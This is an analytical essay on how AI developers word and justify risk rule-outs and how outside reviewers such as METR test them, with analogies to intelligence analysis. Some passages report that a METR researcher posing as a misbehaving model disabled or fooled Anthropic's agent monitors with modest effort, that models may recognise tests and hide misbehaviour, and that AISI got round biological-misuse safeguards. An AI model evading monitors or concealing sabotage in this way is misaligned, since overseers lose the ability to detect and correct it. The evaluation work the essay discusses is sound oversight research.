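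Neither study had a comparison group that worked without numbers, so neither shows that writing numbers down made the analysts more accurate. The written numbers did make it possible to measure how accurate the analysts were and in which direction they erred.

*How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) describes how officials grade a sample of US intelligence reports every year against Intelligence Community Directive 203. They score each tradecraft standard from 0 to 3, except the standard for accurate judgements, because accuracy is too hard to determine. Rising grades may therefore only mean that analysts have learned to write what the graders look for.

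Older reviews did try to check accuracy. In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 of its assessments and found 25 correct, 3 wrong and 8 "not yet proved incorrect". It admitted that it had worded some of them loosely enough to leave a wide margin of error. Riehle adds that the committee had missed the Berlin blockade and the North Korean invasion. An AI developer's long record of correctly ruling out dangers could have the same gap, because it would leave out dangers the developer never tested for.

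### Assigned critics

A group that agrees too easily can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the majority. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of laboratory experiments found that this led to better decisions than relying on an expert's uncriticised recommendation. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared three forms of the role with a group member who really disagreed. The real dissenter led the others to produce more and better solutions than any of the appointed critics did.

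Together, these findings suggest that an appointed critic is better than none, but that colleagues know she is playing a part and may only practise defending what they already think. The experiments did not involve intelligence analysts or AI evaluators, and they mostly measured the quality of people's ideas, not the accuracy of their probabilities. A developer with a sceptic on its staff would probably do better to publish the sceptic's estimate than to assign the role to someone else.

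A developer can also ask each assessor to give reasons against their own judgement, which takes a few minutes per person. The National Academies conclude that people readily find reasons for an explanation they favour, but can also produce reasons against it when required to.

### Rewriting a rule-out

System cards often reduce a rule-out to one sentence, such as "Model B does not reach the threshold for helping a novice make a biological weapon." With invented figures, a fuller version might read:

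> Model B is very unlikely (about 10%) to be able to give a novice enough help to make a known biological weapon. We have low confidence in this estimate because it rests on written tests, without a laboratory trial. Model B scored 31% on 100 questions about laboratory protocols, while the median expert scored 45%. We assume that a model scoring below experts could not make up for a novice's lack of skill, and that better prompting would add no more than ten points. We checked the prompting assumption on Model A but not on Model B. We gave Model A a 4% chance of being able to provide this much help, and our estimate for Model B is higher because it scored eight points more on the same questions. We would withdraw this finding if any set-up brought Model B to 45%, or if novices using it completed laboratory work twice as often as novices with only the internet.

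This takes a paragraph instead of a sentence, but it lets a reader see which parts of the reasoning to question. The most doubtful part is the assumption about prompting, which the developer carried over from Model A. If better prompting added fifteen points instead of ten, Model B would reach 46% and the finding would no longer hold.

Recording the number also makes it harder for later analysts to overlook the doubt, which the one-sentence version would leave out. Suppose the developer is 90% sure that a new Model C is no more capable than Model B, and thinks there is a 50% chance that C reaches the threshold if it is more capable. The chance that C reaches the threshold is then up to 14% (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50%).

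The 10% is in a sense made up, since no formula turns a score on a written test into a chance of helping someone build a weapon. But the developer already had to decide that the chance was low enough for release, and the number shows roughly what it thought the chance was. The evidence on averaging suggests asking several assessors to write down their own figures before they talk to each other, then publishing the average and the range. If the figures range from 2% to 40%, readers should know, just as Kent wanted to know how widely his board's figures varied.

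Nobody may ever learn whether the 10% estimate was right. If no attack happens, the model may have lacked the ability, or nobody may have tried. So developers should also make predictions that can be checked by a set date, such as a 15% chance that someone raises Model B's score to 45% within six months. Once thirty or forty of these have been checked, outsiders could work out whether a developer tends to be overconfident.

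Developers have an incentive to stay vague about probabilities, since publishing a figure such as 10% would attract bad press. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements "to minimize the risk of being wrong", but those analysts aren't selling a product. A developer could first give the figure to the EU's AI Office or an outside reviewer, which would keep it on record without the bad press.

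### Proposals for AI documents

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want regulators to make developers state and defend the assumptions behind their tests, which would in effect make a key assumptions check compulsory. These assumptions include that the developer has thought of the main ways a model could cause harm, that the test tasks stand in well for the real danger, and that testing has brought out the model's full ability. They also cover forecasts about future models.

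They also argue that regulators should halt development when a developer cannot justify its assumptions well enough, and they think that many of the assumptions cannot be well justified at present. This makes the proposal much more demanding than it first sounds. One can support requiring developers to declare their assumptions without supporting the halt, because declared assumptions are useful to a reviewer even when nobody can prove them. But without some penalty such as the halt, a developer could declare a weak assumption and release the model anyway.

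STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological ability. Developers would explain which threat a test relates to, how they scored it, how they elicited the model's abilities and how human experts did on the same questions. They would also say which results would have overturned their conclusion and whether their own staff disagreed about it. STREAM is the easiest of these proposals to adopt because it comes with a short template, but a developer can meet the standard in full even if the test itself is weak.

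A safety case sets out in one place the whole argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with a main claim at the top, narrower claims beneath it and evidence under each one. Industries such as nuclear power have used safety cases for decades. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes linking the claims to measurements that the developer keeps monitoring. If a new prompting method raised a model's hacking score past a set level, software would flag every claim that relied on the old score. Cârlan and colleagues illustrate the idea with a template for cyberattack risk, which shows that it is workable on paper but not that it leads to better decisions.

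A safety case can also fail when its writers already believe the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case, completed the year before the fire, had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for over thirty years, and the work became a paperwork exercise. AI developers who reuse assessments face a similar temptation to assume a new model is safe because earlier models in the series have caused no visible harm.

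System cards already meet some of these standards, and they are best at presenting evidence. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 gives the number of questions, the experts' scores and the model's results, so a reader can disagree with the company's interpretation. Their record on assumptions is mixed. OpenAI is open about the limits of its tests and elicitation, but only in general terms, so a reader can't tell how much a particular finding would change if the elicitation was poor.

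Anthropic's addendum for Claude Opus 4.1 recorded changes fairly well, because it set the new scores beside the old ones and corrected mistakes in the earlier card. Anthropic's summary for Haiku 5.5 was weaker because it left out the uncertainty about Mythos 5.1. METR's review of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max handled the reuse of an earlier conclusion better than either, because it stated which changes would have undermined that conclusion.

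Developers often set a threshold score for an individual test in advance, which partly specifies what would overturn a finding. But passing the threshold usually leads only to more discussion, so readers still can't tell from the card what would change the developer's mind. The largest gap is the lack of probabilities. Published findings get about as exact as "with some uncertainty", which is no clearer than the phrase "serious possibility" in a 1951 US intelligence estimate.

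## How outside reviewers test a developer's assessment

An outside reviewer can ask a developer for the details that a phrase such as "very low risk" leaves out, as METR did in spring 2026 with one section of Anthropic's February risk report. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found that the report's evidence did not establish it.

### How Anthropic ruled out automated research

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that AI models could take over most of the research in an important field. A country that gained a long lead this way might dominate others, and if the field was AI itself, progress could become extremely fast. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe "very low" because it believed Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not yet automate such research. Anthropic assessed only AI research, the field it knows best, and treated it as an early warning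 for other fields.

Anthropic's tests gave this argument little support. The model reached or nearly reached the maximum on most tasks in one of the company's two internal suites of AI research tasks, and it scored 0.613 on the other. Anthropic had decided that if a model scored above 0.6 on that second suite, the company could no longer use the suite to rule out that the model matched an entry-level researcher. Anthropic also tracked how quickly its models were improving and thought the pace had been fairly steady for about a year, but it had low confidence in that estimate.

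The argument therefore depended mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic reported that none of them saw a better than 50% chance that improved tools and supporting software could, within three months, turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Staff had found that the model could not manage a week of loosely defined work by itself and did not know enough about the company to set priorities. They estimated that it raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. Some of the use they described involved earlier checkpoints.

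The system card for Opus 4.6 disclosed that five of the 16 had at first given an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them again and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

### What METR found wrong with the survey

Anthropic supplied its unpublished survey questions for METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The lowest probability staff could choose was "under 50%", so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%.

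Having 16 people give that answer doesn't solve the problem, because all of them might have thought the chance was 40%, which is not a very low risk. METR recommends adding an option such as "under 1%" or letting people write down any percentage.

Anthropic contacted only the five people who gave worrying answers, which could also have biased the result because it corrects mistakes in only one direction. Suppose six of 16 staff think a model meets the threshold, but two of them misread the question and say it doesn't, while two of the other ten misread it and say it does. The first count is still six. If the company then speaks only to the six who said it does, it will correct two answers and report four. METR considered this a minor issue. It had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, although it saw only summaries of the conversations.

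The wording of the survey may have pushed answers the same way. Its title referred to ASL-4, the level Anthropic was trying to rule out, and the most important question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR also doubted that staff could judge the upper limit of a model's abilities after spending little time with it. It had good reason for doubt, because experienced programmers in its own trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

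The sample was also small. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 people at random and all of them had clearly said no, up to about 17% of its technical staff could have disagreed. The same upper bound applies to ChatGPT agent's 16 failed break-ins.

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because a model could be dangerous before it fully automated research. METR gives the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results, while people only choose the overall direction. In that case, progress could speed up enormously. Anthropic had also mostly assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably true, but wanted Anthropic to argue for it explicitly.

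METR rated Anthropic's reasoning separately from the claims themselves:

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | METR's view of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of research | Significant issues | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Agrees |
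| This would also hold if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Agrees |

METR could accept the third claim while doubting the second because it had evidence of its own.

### Evidence that arrived after the release

In the summary published with its review, METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. METR agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately given METR examples of the model's mistakes and details of how staff used it. These suggested a lower risk, but METR still thought it needed evidence from outside the company.

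METR's agreement is therefore good evidence about the model, but it doesn't show that Anthropic knew enough when it released the model in February. Suppose that in February a developer releases a model with a 10% chance of being able to automate research. If the model had that ability, there would be an 80% chance of public reports about it within three months. If no reports appear by May, the chance that the model has the ability falls to about 2%. The developer can then truthfully say that the risk is small, but it accepted a risk about five times as large when it released the model.

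If Anthropic decided that its survey had been right about Opus 4.6 and used the same survey to clear a later, stronger model, it would be relying on the weakest part of the evidence. Much of the support for the Opus 4.6 assessment came from months of public use, which a new model doesn't have on the day of its release.

A lack of reports is also weaker evidence against this risk than against most others, because the organisations best placed to automate AI research are AI companies, which may do so privately and have commercial reasons not to disclose it. METR partly made up for this by looking at some results of Anthropic's internal monitoring.

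### The corrections and the veto

METR began its official review of Anthropic's risk report on 6 March 2026. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April, and published both on 8 May. The original version reviews the report as it stood, and the updated version assumes that Anthropic will correct two errors.

The more serious error concerned one of the five staff whom Anthropic had contacted again, who never directly answered the question about the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but still counted the missing answer as a no. METR thought an accurate summary would say that, after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer. The report's other error was leaving out the word "modest", which the survey had used to describe the improvements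 to the supporting software. The omission made the staff's answers sound slightly more reassuring than they were.

METR still described the corrections as expected when it published, and it isn't clear whether Anthropic has made them. The updated version of the review reports no problems with how Anthropic presented its evidence, but only on the assumption that Anthropic will correct the count. Quoting that rating alongside the uncorrected risk report would credit Anthropic with a change it may not have made. METR recommends reading the original.

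Neither error affected METR's conclusion, and METR did not ask Anthropic to withdraw the model. In practice, the review exposed weaknesses in a method that Anthropic might use again. METR needed private material to find the missing answer.

That access came under a non-disclosure agreement that let Anthropic remove sensitive information before publication, though METR could say if it had done so. Anthropic removed nothing. It could also veto the whole review, because the two organisations were still trying out the process. METR wants to allow only redactions in future reviews.

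Anthropic's veto over publishing METR's review was less powerful than it sounds, because Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, and people would have noticed if it never appeared. It is also reassuring that the published review was so critical. Still, a reviewer who knows the company can block publication may soften a sentence without being asked, and readers can't detect that from the published text.

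### METR's review of the sabotage report

METR had already reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on the same model, published in February. The report covered the risk that Opus 4.6 might use its access to an organisation's systems to cause harm on its own, for example by tampering with safety research. METR saw a version that included five passages removed from the public version, read a draft of Anthropic's internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

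METR (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" and thought Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. It mainly doubted whether Anthropic's tests for bad behaviour were sensitive enough. The model might have recognised that it was being tested, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, so they could have missed more.

Here too, METR said its confidence rested partly on people having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Weeks of use are weaker evidence about sabotage than about ability, because people are less likely to notice a model hiding its behaviour than one openly doing a researcher's job.

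METR published this review on 12 March, a month after the date of the version it had examined. By then, Anthropic had sent METR a revised text dated 3 March, and METR expected the public report to change accordingly. As in the later review, the model had already been released, and METR gave no reason to withdraw it.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined a report on Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. In that report, Anthropic argued that its conclusion would also apply to future models within a stated scope. A reviewer of such a report has to check the scope as well as the finding. If the scope is too broad, the developer could cite the review in support of models that the reviewer never saw.

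### What critics can find in public documents

Critics can still learn a lot about an assessment without private access. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, one AI safety researcher examined its system card and concluded that most of the tests of autonomous work had become too easy, so Anthropic was relying on a staff survey that it described only briefly. METR later reached much the same view of the evidence for the next model, Opus 4.6.

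For Opus 4.5, Anthropic would rule out the capability if most of the staff surveyed thought the model could not do a junior researcher's job and most thought it had less than tripled their productivity. Seven of the 16 respondents could therefore have said the model was able to do the job without preventing a rule-out. The researcher argued that even a quarter of staff saying so would be strong evidence of a substantial chance that they were right.

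The researcher also complained that Anthropic gave no threshold for its judgement about cyberattacks. On biological weapons, Opus 4.5 had come very close to the threshold in the written trial that mattered most. The researcher still agreed with Anthropic's conclusions, relying partly on METR's time horizon measurements and partly on the assumption that the model was not a huge advance on earlier ones. The researcher was therefore also reusing earlier assessments, and would have been much less sure with the system card alone.

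Some of these criticisms concern things METR later asked Anthropic to fix, including how many weeks staff had used the model before answering the survey. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic surveyed a broader group than the heavy users it had asked before, but it did not attribute the change to outside criticism. Developers usually publish a system card when they release the model, so reviewers who rely on the card can at best influence the next release decision.

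Public critics can also compare a company's claims with its record. In August 2026 Anthropic argued in a new risk report that its monitoring would probably catch a model planning serious harm. thezvi (2026) replies in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had failed to notice 141,006 cases in which a model under test had unintended access to the internet. Anthropic found them only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. The objection is strong because it is based on something that actually happened.

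Anthropic lists eight ways in which it thinks a model could cause a catastrophe through misaligned behaviour, and gives reasons why each is unlikely. thezvi also objects that a company will naturally be well prepared for the dangers it has thought of, so its success with those is little evidence of how it would handle the ones it has missed. A fairer check would be for outsiders to propose dangers that Anthropic had not considered and then test its safeguards against them.

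But he also found several of Anthropic's claims hard to judge from outside. A public critic can show that an argument is weak, but often can't tell whether the company has better unpublished evidence.

### What government institutes can test

Government institutes usually test the model itself, so they can find abilities the developer missed. A reviewer who reads only documents is unlikely to do this. The institutes may also have information that companies are not allowed to see. Anthropic, for example, works with the US Department of Energy on nuclear weapons risks.

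Outside reviewers may get only a few days to test a model, as AISI did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, or only an early checkpoint, as it did with Mythos Preview. Reviewers who only test the model may also be unable to judge whether the developer's overall argument is sound, because their tests don't cover the safeguards, the staff surveys or the company's view of acceptable risk.

The clearest effects of government testing have been on safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that it had fixed security flaws in ChatGPT agent that the American institute had found, and that it had strengthened its protections against biological misuse after AISI got round them. These changes made the products safer, and a developer can make them in days with little delay to a launch. It is much harder to find a published case in which an institute's results led a company to cancel a release, though companies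 may have made such decisions privately.

### When Anthropic's policy requires a review

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires outside review of a risk report only when Anthropic judges that a model the report covers has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. Even then, the policy requires review only if the public version omits so much that readers could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with the conclusions.

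Under the first condition, a company that wrongly rules out a capability does not have to let anyone check the mistake. METR's main criticism was that Anthropic had not properly shown that Opus 4.6 was below the capability threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe that it had doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Outside review would be most useful in a close case like this, before the company concludes that it has crossed the threshold.

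The second condition also has a gap, because a company that leaves important evidence out of its report has no need to redact it. METR noted that the section it reviewed had no redactions to assess, yet relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including the survey questions.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the company's board, can fill some of these gaps. Since 29 April 2026 it has been able to request a review of all or part of any risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. thezvi writes that the Trust had not used this power for the August report and thinks it should next time. That seems right, since the August report discusses an internal model, Model 2, that outsiders cannot test.

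Anthropic's rules require a reviewer to have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the company. The reviewer also should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue and success. Neither the people who do the work nor their managers may have family members, partners or housemates at Anthropic. Reviewers may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, so their reviews would not be subject to the veto that METR accepted.

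For now, even a required outside review can arrive after Anthropic's executives have made their decision. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer approve a risk report before they send it to the board and the Trust. Outside reviewers may receive it up to a week after that, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. The company says it will try to move the outside review ahead of the board's. A separate annual check by a third party covers only whether Anthropic followed its procedures, so Anthropic could pass even if a report was badly argued.

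### Evaluators who work inside the company

An evaluator who works inside a company can see evidence while the company is still making its decision. In 2026 a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic with access to its internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for serious misbehaviour. METR (2026) reports that the researcher, playing a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. An outsider could hardly have learned either fact from a system card.

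In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators from outside organisations, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. It isn't yet clear what has come of either pledge. How useful the evaluators are will depend much on whether they see an assessment before the release decision and whether they can publish their objections without the company's permission. They will also need someone other than the company to pay them. Because people who share an office for months tend to become friends, it would be sensible to rotate the evaluators.

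A METR project with four companies shows that developers can give outside reviewers deep access without controlling their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from AI agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part in the study. The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and examine private evidence about how they control their agents. They could decide which private evidence METR disclosed but not what it concluded, as METR (2026) explained when it announced the report. METR also stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing from readers that was important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this point, which is still better than having to trust the developer.

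### How much access a reviewer needs

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside tests of dangerous capabilities:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send requests and read the answers | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| 2 | Also examine some internal data, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words | Substantial | Significant gains in capability |
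| 3 | Examine everything and train the model further | Comprehensive | Very large gains, or releases that depend on the result |

The scheme would help because companies now use the phrase "external testing" for very different arrangements. But it has a weakness when a developer reuses an earlier assessment. If the developer decides that an update is minor, it gives testers the first level of access, where they are least able to discover that the update was not minor. A better rule would be to give testers the second level at first and reduce it only if they agree that little has changed.

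Companies have reason to worry that outside testing could expose their secrets. A tester who sees the probabilities behind a model's answers may be able to work out the model's size and design, and an organisation that reviews several companies could accidentally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can handle most of this with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and systems that let testers study a model without holding a copy of it. This is plausible, since financial auditors routinely see valuable secrets.

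The shortage of time is harder to fix. Some outside evaluations last more than 20 working days, or about four weeks, while OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model. METR took about seven weeks to review one short section of the February report. By the time it published the review, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a stronger model that the review did not cover.

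Reviewers also have to choose what to examine. METR did not look at the chemical and biological sections of the February report. In August Anthropic disclosed that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on conversations in its human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). METR might not have found the problem even if it had looked, but calling the February report "reviewed by METR" would have suggested a much broader check than METR carried out.

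When review is voluntary, the developer chooses who gets access, so the reviewers with the best access have the most reason to stay on good terms with it. Legal requirements can make access depend less on the developer's goodwill, which is one argument for outside evaluation under the EU's Code, despite the Code's exemptions, and for Illinois's audits.

### Team B

Outsiders with good access can still be wrong. In the mid-1970s, critics of the CIA complained that its estimates understated Soviet military power. In 1976 the agency's director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to let panels of outside experts examine the same secret intelligence and write competing assessments. The best-known panel, usually called Team B, studied Soviet strategic aims under Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian.

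Team B made some fair criticisms. It objected that the official estimates contained careful counts of weapons but too little about what Soviet leaders wanted, and that analysts tended to assume those leaders thought like Americans.

Its own judgements were often worse than the ones it criticised. It suggested that the Soviet Union might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice as many as the country actually had. It found no evidence that the Soviet navy had a working way to detect submarines other than by sound, but treated this as a sign that such a system might exist in secret, a mistake that analysts of Iraq's weapons later repeated.

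The choice of members explains much of this. The organisers deliberately picked people who already took a darker view of Soviet intentions than the CIA did. The Senate's intelligence committee reviewed the exercise in 1978 and objected that the panel represented only one part of the range of expert opinion. Although Team B was independent of the CIA, its members' agreement added little because they had started from similar views.

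Team B shows that confident outsiders can change official opinion even when they are wrong. The official estimate that year was grimmer than earlier ones, although historians disagree about how much the panel contributed. Leaks of the panel's work also helped opponents of arms control.

An AI company could err by choosing only reviewers who expect disaster or only reviewers who think the danger is exaggerated. It would do better to pick reviewers who disagree and ask each for a separate assessment with probabilities, so that others can eventually judge the reviewers as well as the company. METR criticised Anthropic for a survey in which the lowest option was "under 50%", but METR itself endorsed a "very low" risk without giving a number. The closest it came was suggesting "under 1%" as an answer for staff who considered the capability very unlikely.

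## What happens when an earlier judgement is revised

A developer that raises its estimate of a model has usually learned something about that model, but it can rewrite a threshold without learning anything new about any model. Developers changed many of their own judgements in 2026, and the press mostly described both kinds of change as companies tightening or loosening their safety rules.

### OpenAI's estimates of cyberattack ability

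OpenAI's judgement of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks rose quickly within a year:

| Date | OpenAI's judgement |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Coming models will probably reach High |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, treated as High as a precaution |
| 7 August 2026 | "Cannot rule out" that Astra reaches Critical |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra reaches Critical |
| 17 November 2026 | Both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reach Critical |

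Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported OpenAI's December warning. The February designation only weakly confirms that forecast. OpenAI applied the label as a precaution, so it shows only that the company could no longer rule out High.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) points out that the August judgement was not a classification either. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI still responded to the judgement by expanding its safety testing and pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

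OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before deployment for models that reach High, and during development only for models that reach Critical. OpenAI began applying the stricter standard to Astra before it knew that the framework required it. If it had waited for the classification, its staff could have kept working with a Critical model under weaker security for another 25 days. OpenAI would have lost some time if Astra had turned out to be only High. Risking that loss seems worthwhile, and the case shows that a developer can act on an estimate that is still uncertain.

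The November designations cover Sol, a much cheaper model than the new Astra. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), OpenAI intends Sol for everyday work and charges a quarter as much per token for it as for Astra. Eleven weeks after OpenAI first rated any model Critical, an attacker who got round the safeguards could therefore afford four times as many attempts with Sol, which is rated Critical, as with Astra. OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters, so the safety of the release depends on those measures.

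InfoCity reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model to reach High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. Anthropic uses a different threshold for automated research, so the High label does not show that OpenAI's model is ahead of Anthropic's in this field.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned behaviour "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and raised the rating to "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to consider how its models tend to behave and how well it monitors them, as well as what they can do. A model that behaves just like its predecessor could therefore get a worse rating because it is better at hiding things, or because the company has found a flaw in its monitoring.

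The change in wording from "very low" risk for Opus 5 to "low" for Opus 5.5 does not by itself show that Opus 5.5 behaves worse, or how much the risk rose. The risk doubled if "very low" means about 0.5% and "low" means about 1%, but it rose fiftyfold if they mean 0.1% and 5%. A later claim that a new model is "no riskier than Opus 5.5" will use a higher level of risk as its baseline than the same claim about Opus 5 would, and readers won't be able to tell this from the claim alone.

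### The threshold for new biological weapons

In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. The earlier wording comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February:

| | February 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | Threat actors such as a moderately resourced team backed by experts | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
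| What the model does | "Significantly" helps them make or obtain a weapon and use it | Stands in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists (perhaps hundreds), so that the team can do everything from design to use |
| Possible harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Compared with | Not specified | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

The new threshold is easier to reach in that the weapon can be less harmful, but harder in that the model must be able to replace a leading specialist, not just give significant help. A model that could replace such a specialist on a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 would meet the new threshold but not the old one. A model that halved the time a team needs to make something far worse would meet only the old threshold if the team still had to recruit the specialist. A model will probably become a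 very useful assistant to such a team before it can replace the team's best scientist, so the new threshold may well take longer to reach in practice.

The comparison with 2023 is an improvement. Like Anthropic's old fourfold rule, it keeps a series of small gains from going unnoticed.

Anthropic said it changed the wording "to better track the threat model of concern". The new text describes the danger more precisely, which should help testers decide what to measure. But Anthropic's reason doesn't explain why a large amount of help should no longer count if the team still needs its specialist.

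Two weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 to be below the threshold. Its system card said that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This closely resembles the old wording, but the old threshold also required potential harm far beyond COVID-19, so the statement doesn't establish that Mythos 5 would have crossed it. Anthropic could have settled that question by judging the model under both versions. The timing isn't reliable evidence of motive, because a company that expects a stronger model has good reasons to check its thresholds beforehand, whether it wants a clearer rule or a more convenient one.

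The result had limited consequences. If a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses and to share policy recommendations with governments, but it does not promise to withhold the model. Anthropic later put broad restrictions on Opus 5.5 even though it judged that model to be below the threshold.

The revision changed the meaning of "below the novel weapons threshold" between February and June, so two such findings in a row do not show that both models passed the same test. Developers should state the policy version beside each finding.

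### Defining automated research

Anthropic has also had trouble defining when AI has begun to automate AI research. In February it set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year. This could mean either that AI capabilities improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant the first, which is harder to reach because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

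Anthropic illustrates the difference with effective compute. If computing power triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold. At twice that rate of progress, two such years of growth happen in one, so effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9).

In July Anthropic ruled out another reading of the threshold, under which a model could cross it by doubling the pace of progress relative to what it would have been without AI. Suppose effective compute had been growing ninefold a year and, without AI's help, would have slowed to threefold, which is half the pace because ninefold growth would then take two years. If AI tools kept growth at ninefold, this would not cross the threshold under the July wording, because the overall pace would not have changed. A model can still cross it by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and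 engineers at up to about five times their cost.

Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which better AI builds better AI at an increasing pace. If other factors keep slowing progress, AI's contribution may only keep the old trend going. This fairly describes what the company wants to detect.

However, the slowdown might not last. In the example, if a new supply of chips restored the old ninefold growth while AI tools still doubled the pace, growth would jump to 81-fold a year. Anthropic would have depended heavily on AI for its research all along without crossing the threshold. METR had already objected that AI could speed up research enormously before fully automating it, and the July wording does little to address that concern.

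The definition affects more than this one finding, because a model that crosses this threshold counts as "highly capable" under Anthropic's policy. That status is one of the conditions for compulsory outside review and also determines when the company has to delay its own work.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures could not keep up.

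In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with narrower commitments. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes that it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will also delay until its own protections are as good as theirs.

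Neither commitment applies if Anthropic is level with a careless rival. In that situation, a pause would hurt the company most and, in Anthropic's view, do the least good. Anthropic argues in the policy that if careful developers stop, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone if competitors were "blazing ahead".

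Anthropic gives further reasons in its announcement of the new policy, also called *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It had found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because stronger models were available by the time it ended. Governments had done less than Anthropic hoped. Some safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, for example, had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

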